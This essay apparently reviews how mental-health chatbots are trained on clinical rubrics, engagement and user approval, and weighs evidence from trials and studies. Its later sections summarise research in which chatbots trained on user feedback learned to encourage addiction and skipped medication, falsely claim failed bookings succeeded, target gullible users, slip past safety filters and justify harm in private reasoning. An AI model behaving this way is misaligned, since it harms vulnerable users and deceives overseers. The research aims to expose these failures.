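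In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, trained a chatbot for the first psychiatric interview, using a rubric, and then tested it with people. In this interview, a clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and drafts a plan. Their simulated patients held back important facts until the chatbot earned their trust or asked the right question. To learn enough for a diagnosis, the chatbot therefore had to be kind and also ask the right questions without interrogating the patients.

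The reward gives up to 3 points for clinical quality, about half of them for diagnosis and management, and then subtracts penalties. The chatbot loses 3 points for recommending a treatment that is dangerous for that patient, 2 for missing a warning sign, and 1.5 for sending someone in a crisis to care that isn't urgent enough. One dangerous recommendation can therefore cancel a perfect score for clinical quality. The chatbot also loses points if it takes more than about 30 turns in an interview, whereas an engagement target would reward longer conversations.

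Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases, each talking to the trained chatbot and to the same model without the training. Another 15 psychiatrists marked the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 cases (76.7%), and its list of possible diagnoses got a favourable rating in 68.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the untrained one. The psychiatrists playing patients also found it more empathetic, so training on clinical standards didn't seem to make the chatbot less appealing to users. However, its interviews took a median of 60 turns, against 8 for the untrained version, and a psychiatrist acting a part may be more patient than somebody in distress.

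The system's absolute performance was modest. It recommended treatment that was both appropriate and comprehensive in only 46.7% of the interviews. In a separate simulation of 256 cases designed to provoke mistakes, it failed to direct the patient to urgent enough care in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5% before training. No real patients have used the system, and Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready to work without a clinician.

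This study also gives a less flattering picture of automatic marking than TherapyGym. The marking model's scores had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.58 with the psychiatrists' scores, much as in TherapyGym, but the two sets of marks disagreed about how much the training had helped. The table gives the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across cases:

| Who played the patient | Who marked the transcript | Gain from training |
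|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Model | 1.48 |
| Model | Model | 2.11 |

A developer who relied on simulation alone would have estimated the gain at three times the psychiatrists' figure. Some of the gap may be noise, since only one psychiatrist marked each transcript and inconsistent marks lower this measure. But the marking model also came from the same family as the model that supplied the rewards. When Schmidgall and colleagues used another company's model to mark a larger set of simulated interviews, the gain in the reward was about two-fifths smaller. A developer could tell from the simulation that the trained chatbot was better, but not by how much or in which cases.

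### Judging a whole course of therapy

Both systems learned from single conversations, but a course of therapy lasts for weeks and can go wrong gradually. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can identify good counselling across six sessions, using 118 CBT cases from published and synthetic sources. At each point in a case, a reward model receives a summary of the therapy so far and chooses between possible replies.

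The right answer is the counsellor's reply in the case. Language models wrote the wrong answers, and were instructed to include a subtle fault based on one or more of 21 complaints that therapy clients have made. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked a sample of 200 pairs of right and wrong answers, and picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

The best reward model picked the counsellor's reply 86.5% of the time against one rival and 67.0% of the time against four, an average of 76.7%. Zhou and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of weakness, but it is smaller than expected if the model's errors were independent, in which case it would beat all four rivals 0.865⁴, or 56%, of the time. The errors still matter for training, because a chatbot tries out thousands of replies and learns just as much from one the reward model prefers by mistake.

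The type of error is more worrying, because the reward models were better at spotting overt faults, such as judging or belittling the client, than harms that build up over time, such as a loss of hope or problems that get worse after therapy. Reassurance that keeps health anxiety going for months would be a harm of the second kind. Some of the models tested were small or already old, so newer ones may do better. Giving three of the tested models reference material on CBT raised their accuracy by two to eight percentage points.

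The list of complaints could count against exposure therapy, because it includes "Unpleasant Feelings During Therapy" and fear of the therapy process, both of which exposure therapy causes on purpose. PRMB reduces this risk by always counting the counsellor's reply as right, even if it would make the client uncomfortable. But a developer who used the complaints directly as penalties could train a chatbot to avoid exposure, and would again be rewarding momentary comfort.

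### Scores built from features of the text

Clinicians' time is expensive, and some developers replace their judgement with properties of the text that software can measure. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained GPT-2, a very small and old language model, on scripts from a television drama about a therapist. They then improved it with a reward that adds up five scores:

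- fluency, with deductions for repetition
- whether the chatbot names the emotion that the therapist in the script showed
- similarity in meaning between the reply and the user's message
- the output of a program that detects empathetic language
- how positive the reply sounds

A reply can do well on all five measures in Zhang and Ive's reward, which they call clinical, without helping anybody. The reward avoids the known mistake of scoring replies by how many words they share with a reference answer, but it does score similarity in meaning, and the surest way to match the meaning of a message is to repeat it. Zhang and Ive noticed their model doing this. When a user wrote that an ex kept texting and that they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect they gave similarity too much weight.

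The AI might ask the woman with the headache, "So you're worried that it could be a tumour?" Adding "I'm sure you'll be fine" would probably raise the scores for empathy and positive tone. Listing warning signs such as seizures and weakness would probably lower the score for tone, though that list is the part of the answer most likely to save a life. Although this reward doesn't use user ratings, it would favour much the same reply as they do.

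The emotion score shows that a feature can improve with little benefit. After training, the model named the right emotion 99.3% of the time, but the therapists in the scripts were mostly neutral, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model had learned to heavily favour "neutral" as its answer. Another language model rated the practical helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and the average rose only from 1.48 before the reward training to 1.49 after it.

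### Whether patients of skilled therapists recover

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, is based on clinicians' judgement and has been through a trial with patients. Experts wrote the conversations it learned from rather than marking its replies during training, so it was trained to continue a dialogue as they would have. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, the team that wrote these simulated CBT sessions included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The project took more than 100,000 hours of human work.

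Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot study as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment* notes that the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional access for another four. The other 104 waited eight weeks for access.

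The results below come from National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial:

| Symptoms | Measure | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Fall in PHQ-9 with Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Depression | Fall in PHQ-9 on the waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | Effect size (d) compared with waiting | 0.84 | 0.79 |
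| Weight concerns | Effect size (d) compared with waiting | 0.82 | 0.63 |

People used Therabot for about six hours on average and sent it 260 messages. The benefits were large for so little use, and they lasted for the month after the prompts stopped. Participants also liked the chatbot and said they trusted it about as much as they would a human professional. In this group, at least, expert-written therapy and user approval did not conflict.

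People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much on the PHQ-9 by week eight as those with Therabot, so a good part of the improvement can't be credited to Therabot. The difference between the groups was 3.5 points at week four and 3.7 at week eight, which is below the 5-point fall that researchers usually treat as meaningful for one patient. Everyone knew which group they were in, about a quarter were already having other treatment, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably keener on the idea than most patients. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

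A bigger gap for this debate is that nobody compared Therabot with a similar chatbot trained on ratings. The trial shows that a chatbot built on experts' examples can help people more than waiting does, but not that the examples were the reason. Six hours with any reasonably kind chatbot might have helped too.

Research on human therapists bears more directly on the question, and it weakens the case for training on clinicians' marks. In 2010, the psychologists Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber pooled 36 studies that compared therapists' fidelity with their patients' outcomes. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Taken at face value, competence explained about half of 1% of the variation in patients' results. If the same were true of chatbots, TherapyGym's reward would measure something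 that hardly affects recovery.

Noisy ratings explain only a small part of why the correlation is so low. An early study of the rating scale that TherapyGym uses estimated its reliability at 0.59. At that reliability, noise shrinks a correlation to √0.59, or 77%, of its true value, so correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.07 to only about 0.09.

Restricted range is a better defence. The therapists in these studies had mostly had training and supervision in the treatment, so they differed much less in skill than all the people, or programs, that might offer therapy. A narrow range hides a real relationship, in the same way that height says little about who wins among professional basketball players. If the correlation in the full range is r, and the spread of skill in the study is a fraction u of the full spread, the study will find:

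r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the true correlation is 0.3 and trial therapists have a quarter of the full spread, the formula gives 0.08, close to what Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found for competence. Nobody knows the real values, so this only shows that their result is compatible with a moderate effect of skill.

The argument from restricted range also suggests a limit on how far to train. The studies don't rule out a large benefit from raising a chatbot's score from 0.9 to 3.4 on the rating scale, because few therapists in a trial would score as low as 0.9. But the argument gives no reason to think that going from 4 to 5 would help patients, since the studies found almost no benefit in that range. A developer might therefore do better to treat clinicians' marks as a minimum standard than to maximise them.

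Therapists may also adjust their approach to the patient. If they follow the manual more strictly when a patient is doing badly, adherence will look useless or harmful in the records even when it helps. The pooled results also varied considerably between studies, and competence mattered more in those that treated depression. A direct test would randomly assign patients to the trained or untrained version of TherapyGym's chatbot and compare their symptoms at week eight. The untrained version would first need outside safeguards because it often failed to respond to a crisis.

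Clinicians' marks are useful for safety whether or not they correlate with average symptoms. We don't need a correlation with PHQ-9 scores to know that a chatbot should respond when a user says she plans to kill herself. Mishandled crises are also too rare to learn from in outcome data. If the chatbot mishandles a crisis for one user in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 completed questionnaires will probably see no cases, and the users who came to harm may be the least likely to fill in the form. A simulation can include thousands of crises, and a rubric can penalise every poor response, including a failure to ask a necessary question. As Schmidgall and colleagues point out, a filter on the chatbot's output can block a dangerous prescription, but it has nothing to block when the chatbot never asks the question that would have revealed the danger.

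## Does more use make people healthier?

The case for keeping users in an app relied on the assumption that a person who stays because of a reminder benefits as much as one who would have stayed anyway. If that is wrong, a developer can train a product on engagement and double its use without making its users healthier.

Most of the evidence compares people who chose to use an app a lot with people who chose to use it a little. A few trials instead randomly assigned some people a product that encourages more use, then compared symptoms between the groups.

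### Heavy users and light users

*Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 randomised trials of digital mental-health programmes, most of them computer-based CBT courses. In 20 trials with 1,808 participants, use had a correlation of about 0.24 with improvement, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For programmes without a coach or therapist, the correlation was 0.23. In five other trials, which compared heavier and lighter users as groups, the heavier users did better by 0.40 standard deviations (reported as g = −0.40, where the minus sign presumably marks a fall in symptoms).

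These figures cover only the number of modules, sessions or activities a person completed. Too few trials reported minutes or logins for Gan and colleagues to pool them. When trials measured several kinds of use, the results often differed between them. In a mindfulness course for cancer patients, people who completed more exercises improved more, but logins, time online and emails were not linked to improvement. Students who completed more of the social challenges in Nod, an app for lonely first-year students, became less lonely, while the number of pages they opened made no difference. In two trials of an online course for severe health anxiety, people who completed more modules also improved more.

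Sixteen of the 35 trials found no significant link between any measure of use and improvement, and five found a link for some measures but not others.

The largest study of a newer chatbot is of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted its users into five patterns: early dropouts (52.2%), weekly users (25.3%), concentrated users (16.8%), intensive users (4.1%) and power users (1.6%).

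Only 298 people, or 0.3% of the sample, gave both depression and anxiety scores at the start and again three weeks later. Their depression scores fell by 0.51 standard deviations and their anxiety scores by 0.57. People whose depression improved more also tended to be heavier users. Wolfe and colleagues then repeated the comparison in 23,813 people, using model-predicted PHQ-9 scores. These predicted scores fell by 0.13 standard deviations in early dropouts and 0.54 in power users.

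A predicted score is a much weaker measurement than a completed form. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) adapted an open-weight language model to predict a single score from a user's first week of conversation with Ash. They trained it on data from 3,111 people who had filled in the PHQ-9, plus about 2,400 whose scores were estimated by other models. In 422 people kept out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores and missed them by four points on average. The predictions also tended toward the middle of the scale, and the model put only one of 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band.

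If the April study used a similar model, part of its gradient could come from differences in the amount of text per user. Imperfect predictions shrink an effect size in proportion to their correlation with the real scores, and someone who quits after two conversations leaves little text to predict from. If that correlation were 0.7 for power users and 0.35 for early dropouts, the same real improvement would look twice as large in the power users. This could account for much of the fourfold difference, but not all of it.

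Slingshot's own researchers also did much of the work. The April study has six authors, and four of them (Su, Tieleman, Hull and Stamatis) list the company as their affiliation in the paper on predicted scores.

A second Ash study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), looked at daily life instead of symptoms. Ash offers users a short questionnaire every two weeks, and the study analysed 1,284 new users who answered it at the start and at week four. The questionnaire asked about satisfaction with life, satisfaction with relationships, sleep, and how many days in the past week they had left home. All four improved slightly, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

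The number of messages people sent did not predict any of the four results. Active days, sessions and minutes each predicted all four, but each explained less than 1.2% of the variation that remained after accounting for people's first answers. Ten more active days in the month were associated with a life-satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to encourage regular visits than long conversations. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small differences, since the link between messages and life satisfaction only just missed significance (p = 0.06). The sample was also unusual, in that half logged more than 39 hours with Ash in four weeks, though the app may have been idle for some of that time. Two of the study's four authors work for Slingshot, and the other two disclose payments or funding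 from it.

Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, had a group of users who improved with much less use. In a study from its maker, Hoffman, Flom and colleagues (2023), in *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, grouped 202 people by how they used the app, how they felt about working with it and whether they applied its advice. The "efficient engagers" used it least:

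| Group | People | PHQ-8 at start | Fall by week 8 | Applied the advice to a large or very large extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 81 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 44% |
| Early users | 58 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Efficient engagers | 63 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 71% |

The efficient engagers improved significantly more than the typical users, but not more than the early users. They also started with the highest scores, and high scores tend to fall on their own. That probably doesn't explain all of their improvement, because they also finished with the lowest average, about 5.0 compared with 6.3 for typical users. Under an engagement target, they would have ranked as the product's weakest customers. Hoffman and colleagues warn against labelling such people as dropouts.

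Regular visits, which looked mildly helpful in the Ash data, were associated with worse depression symptoms in another app. In *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty surveyed 112 users of Mental, a chatbot app marketed mainly to men. Users who had long sessions in clusters, with gaps between the clusters, averaged 3.5 on the PHQ-8, while those who had short sessions at regular intervals averaged 10.6. But McAlister and colleagues measured symptoms only once, so they couldn't tell what caused the difference. Brief, regular use may do little good, or people who feel bad may keep checking in, as the woman with the headache does.

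### How a useless app can look effective

App use can be correlated with recovery even when the app doesn't help people recover. Suppose an app has 200 users, and half of them have a partner who helps them keep to their plans. Of these 100 people, 80 use the app heavily, and the recovery rate is 60% for heavy and lighter users alike. Of the other 100, only 20 use the app heavily, and the recovery rate is 20%, again regardless of use.

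| | Heavy users | Heavy users who recover | Light users | Light users who recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a helpful partner | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Without one | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Heavy users recover almost twice as often as light users. The correlation between heavy use and recovery is 0.24, about the same as in the pooled trials. But if the developer persuades everyone to use the app heavily, the overall recovery rate will stay at 40%.

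A researcher who knew about the partners could compare people in the same situation and would find no difference. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. In one of the trials that Gan and colleagues reviewed, people who completed more sessions had less depression afterwards, as did people who spent more time on the programme. Neither link was significant once the analysis adjusted for email support. The trials in the review randomly assigned people to get a programme or not, but participants still decided how much of it to complete.

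Recovery can also change how much people use an app. It may give them more energy for the exercises, which makes use look helpful, or lead them to delete the app, which makes heavy use look harmful. An earlier pilot of Ash, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), found that the association between use and symptoms depended on whether and how fast a person's symptoms were falling. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether use or improvement came first.

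People who stop answering questionnaires can distort the comparison in either direction. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better. If half of the light users in the example who stay ill never send a final form, the recovery rate on the remaining forms is 44% instead of 28%, and the gap between heavy and light users shrinks from 24 percentage points to 8. If half of the light users who recover never send one instead, the rate falls to 16% and the gap widens to 36 points.

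### Trials that increased use

A trial can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to a more or less engaging product and comparing everyone in each group, including those who hardly used their product. One such trial compared Limbic Care, a generative AI app that delivers CBT, with a PDF workbook containing the same lessons and exercises. It enrolled 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. The app's developers ran the trial and paid people for completing weekly surveys, but not for using either product. About 83% of each group completed the final survey, so missing answers are a much smaller problem than in most app data.

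| Average over six weeks | Therapy app | PDF workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 2.70 | 3.46 |

The app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook group opened the workbook, and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms improved at about the same rate in both groups. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, which may be because that group started about a point higher. After adjusting for this, the groups did not differ significantly. Sleep and everyday functioning also improved at similar rates.

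The app group spent 45 more minutes on the material and improved by 0.16 more points on the PHQ-9, or roughly 0.2 points per extra hour. The margin of error for that hourly estimate runs from about 0.9 points worse to 1.3 points better. The estimate ignores differences between the groups at the start and assumes that the app could affect depression only by getting people to spend more time on the material.

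But an hour in six weeks is still very little. The trial suggests that increasing use from 15 minutes to an hour makes no large difference, but it doesn't show what ten hours would do. Therabot's users spent about six hours with it and improved more than people on a waiting list, but nobody assigned some of them to use it more than others. Screen time also leaves out the practice people do away from the screen. A person can learn an exercise from a workbook in five minutes and practise it for weeks.

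The developers found a more encouraging result when they looked at what people did inside the app. In its guided sessions, the chatbot asks about a problem, tries to identify what keeps it going and recommends exercises to match. Among people who completed more of these sessions, anxiety fell faster, as did a score for impairment at work, at home and in relationships. The link with depression was not quite statistically significant. Free conversation was the most popular feature, used at least once by 82% of the group, but it had no significant link with improvement on any measure.

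This subgroup finding is much weaker evidence than the main result because people chose whether to do a guided session. Only 94 of the 322 people in the app group completed one, and they may have been more motivated or had a problem that suited the exercises. The developers compared them with 90 people in the other group who looked at six or more pages of the workbook for at least five minutes. Both sets of people were self-selected, in different ways, so the comparison was no longer randomized. Anxiety, depression and sleep did not differ significantly between them. Impairment did (p = 0.033), but that is weak evidence when it is one of four outcomes.

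Personalisation had a similar effect on meditation. In *MindfulAgents*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an app that uses several language-model programs to create guided sessions. One works from templates approved by meditation experts, another prompts the user to reflect on her mood and past practice, and a third adapts the script to her answers. The comparison app looked much the same but chose a ready-made script to match her goal, such as relieving stress.

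Everyone first took a two-week course of lessons and then had two weeks to meditate as much or as little as they liked. The final groups were small, with 29 people using the personalised app and 33 using the other. Those with the personalised app averaged 0.94 sessions a day, compared with 0.40, and the difference lasted throughout the two weeks. (The total session counts suggest a somewhat smaller gap, of about 15 sessions per person compared with eight or nine.)

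The personalised group also improved more on a mindfulness questionnaire, which covers skills such as observing one's thoughts without judging them. The two groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or sleep. Wu and colleagues highlight an improvement in mood among people who used the personalised app, but the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.917, so there is no sign that personalisation caused the improvement.

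A trial this small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful effect on anxiety. Two weeks may also be too short. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that people need about 160 hours of lifetime practice before their distress falls by a clinically important amount. At 0.94 ten-minute sessions a day, that would take nearly three years. But the estimate comes from comparing people who practised for different amounts of time, so it has the same weakness as the other correlations.

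Another pilot suggests that just adding a chatbot does not make people practise more. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) randomly assigned people to practise mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, in one of three formats, with a target of at least four sessions a week. People using a generative chatbot built around the therapy met the target in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for those using a web version and 42% for those using a different chatbot. Each group had only 13 to 15 people in this analysis, which left out participants who had not followed the protocol. The study explicitly does not treat use as evidence of clinical response.

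### Kinds of use that could still be targets

Completing parts of a treatment is the most plausible target of this kind. It had the clearest link with recovery in the older trials, and the guided-session result is consistent with this, though neither shows cause. It also fits the meaningful engagement framework, in which developers try to increase only the behaviour that is supposed to make the treatment work. For example, a person with health anxiety who finishes an exercise on leaving a worry unanswered has at least practised something relevant, whereas sending 40 messages about a headache may be the habit she needs to break.

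What people do outside the app may matter even more, and usage logs don't record it. In the Woebot study, the group that used the app least was the most likely to apply its advice in daily life. A developer could ask users once a week whether they had tried the last exercise and what happened. Their answers would be less complete than session logs and easier to exaggerate, but closer to what the treatment is trying to change.

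For skills that take repetition, such as meditation, the number of sessions is a reasonable measure of practice. The personalised meditation app raised both practice and mindfulness, which gives some experimental support for using session counts as the training target when the only aim is to teach mindfulness. That support doesn't yet extend to apps that promise relief from anxiety or insomnia.

There is also a limited case for rewarding early retention. More than half of Ash's users dropped out early, some of them probably before they reached anything that could help. Training could reward a product for getting a new user through the first few exercises, but not for keeping her after that. Regular visits are harder to judge, because they were associated with better results in Ash and more symptoms in Mental. Randomly assigning users to different reminder schedules would be a fairly cheap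 way to test whether regular visits help, provided that the developer collected symptom scores from everyone, including people who ignored the reminders.

Of the measures of use, total messages and minutes have the weakest evidence linking them to better health. Among Ash users, message volume did not predict any of the four measures of daily life, and nearly four times as many minutes with the CBT app brought no detectable extra improvement. They are also the easiest measures for a chatbot to raise, because it can just ask another question.

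## What models learn when they are trained on approval

Ratings look like a safer target than minutes of use because a chatbot has to give users something they like to earn a good rating. The case against ratings has so far rested largely on a hypothetical chatbot that drifted towards reassurance because its users rated reassurance higher. Researchers and companies have also trained real models on approval, both simulated and from actual users, and described how the models changed.

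### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when only its users' feedback counts. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In the setting they call therapy-talk, a simulated user tells the chatbot about one of 12 problems, such as drinking, gambling, smoking or anger, and the chatbot replies once. Training repeats four steps:

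1. The chatbot replies to a large number of users it has never met before.
2. Another copy of Llama plays each user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO updates the chatbot, which then starts the next round.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Ordinary preference training needs two replies to the same prompt, but users who click a thumb have usually seen only one. KTO can learn from single replies marked good or bad. For each reply it calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a reference copy of the model. It also estimates z, the average drift of the model's replies. Training then tries to raise these values:

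- Thumbs-up: σ(β(r − z))
- Thumbs-down: σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which ranges from 0 to 1, and Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. If z is 0, raising r from 0 to 10 on a well-liked reply increases its value from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising r from 20 to 30 adds only 0.07. Training therefore gains little from raising r further on replies the model has already learned.

Before training, almost none of the chatbot's replies in therapy-talk were problematic. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users to act on their temptations. When a chef who had promised to stay clean after an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained chatbot told him it was "perfectly fine". It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever.

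In another setting, users were unsure about a risky choice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies higher. When a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug, the trained chatbot suggested "a little break". In a third setting, a booking tool always failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, which means getting positive feedback in ways that harm or mislead the person who gives it.

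The experiment shows what training does when users prefer harmful replies. It can't show that real patients have this preference, because the therapy users were simulated, wanted encouragement and rated it highly. The result was not guaranteed, since the model's safety training worked against these replies and KTO could learn only from replies the chatbot happened to produce.

### Finding the users who reward it

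Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of therapy-talk in which only some users were exploitable, while the others gave good ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

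Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. One comparison used two versions of a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, one described in his profile as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot praised the independent man for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

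A hypothetical example shows why the majority's preference for sound advice didn't protect the minority. Suppose 98% of users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. A chatbot that has to treat everyone alike does far better with sound advice, which averages 7.92, than with encouragement, which averages 2.14. But a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can average 8.02 by giving encouragement only to the 2%. The developer sees a small rise in satisfaction, and 49 out of 50 conversations look fine.

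*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, suggests that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. Similarly, in an app with a million users, a 2% minority would be 20,000 people, which is plenty to learn from.

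In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to tell who was exploitable just as well from an arbitrary sign as from a description of the user as gullible. In this case, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the chatbot used the next turn of the conversation to tell them apart, and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others, so some people who would have rewarded good advice also got bad advice.

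A product that stores past conversations would have much better information about the woman with the headache, because she has asked a similar question on each of the last four nights and liked the reassuring answers.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. One mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, but this helped little in therapy-talk, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

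The other was a filter, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried several versions of the filter: a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that also used some of the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version did so reliably, and it failed in two ways.

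In therapy-talk, the filter was good at recognising harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. This happened because slightly more encouraging replies earned higher ratings among those that passed the filter, and the chatbot took that pattern further than any example it had seen. Late in training, the filter was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. It told a man worried about subtitles at a film festival that reading them could be tiring. The filter mostly let such replies through, even though the researchers had instructed it to look for deception.

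The therapy-talk failure is more worrying for health anxiety. A developer could run the same filter on finished replies and block the advice about heroin. But a reply telling a woman that her headache is probably tension doesn't look harmful on its own, so the filter would pass every reply like it, and the ratings of those replies would keep training the chatbot to give more reassurance.

Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the user's profile said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The chatbot still recommended it, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The training had not used a scratchpad, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications.

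### Why the usual tests missed it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate or useful. Williams and colleagues ran two established tests of it. One asks quiz questions with and without a hint about the answer the user believes, and measures how much the hint changes the model's accuracy. The other asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and checks whether they become kinder when the user claims to like it. A third test measures how readily a model completes sentences with toxic text. The published version, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gives the scores, on which lower is better:

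| Model | Sycophancy, quiz | Sycophancy, comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored about the same on the tests as before training. The test prompts had no profile suggesting a gullible user, so they never triggered the behaviour. The safety examples made the tests more misleading, because the model scored much better than the original while still encouraging addictions. Catching the problem requires testing the model on conversations like those it trained on, including its memory of each user, and outsiders usually can't do that.

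The experiment has clear limits. Models simulated the users, rated the replies and judged the harm. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to show much. Results were similar in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and all date from 2024. A more capable model might be less swayed by its raters, or better at identifying users to exploit. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the related problem of models that become misaligned as they compete for audiences, but it does not replicate the therapy experiment.

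Some evidence from real people supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. These cases are weak evidence, because the platforms also offer artificial friends and partners, which may attract more vulnerable users.

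### Training on hearts

Meta has trained a model on approval from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used "love" reactions, the heart that people can add to a reply in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, of which they made sure that a tenth had hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then combined its score with scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users:

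| Weight on hearts | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The 9.7% rise has a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues write in their summary that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, but this is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in helpfulness in the version that gained 28%. Safety scores also dropped somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

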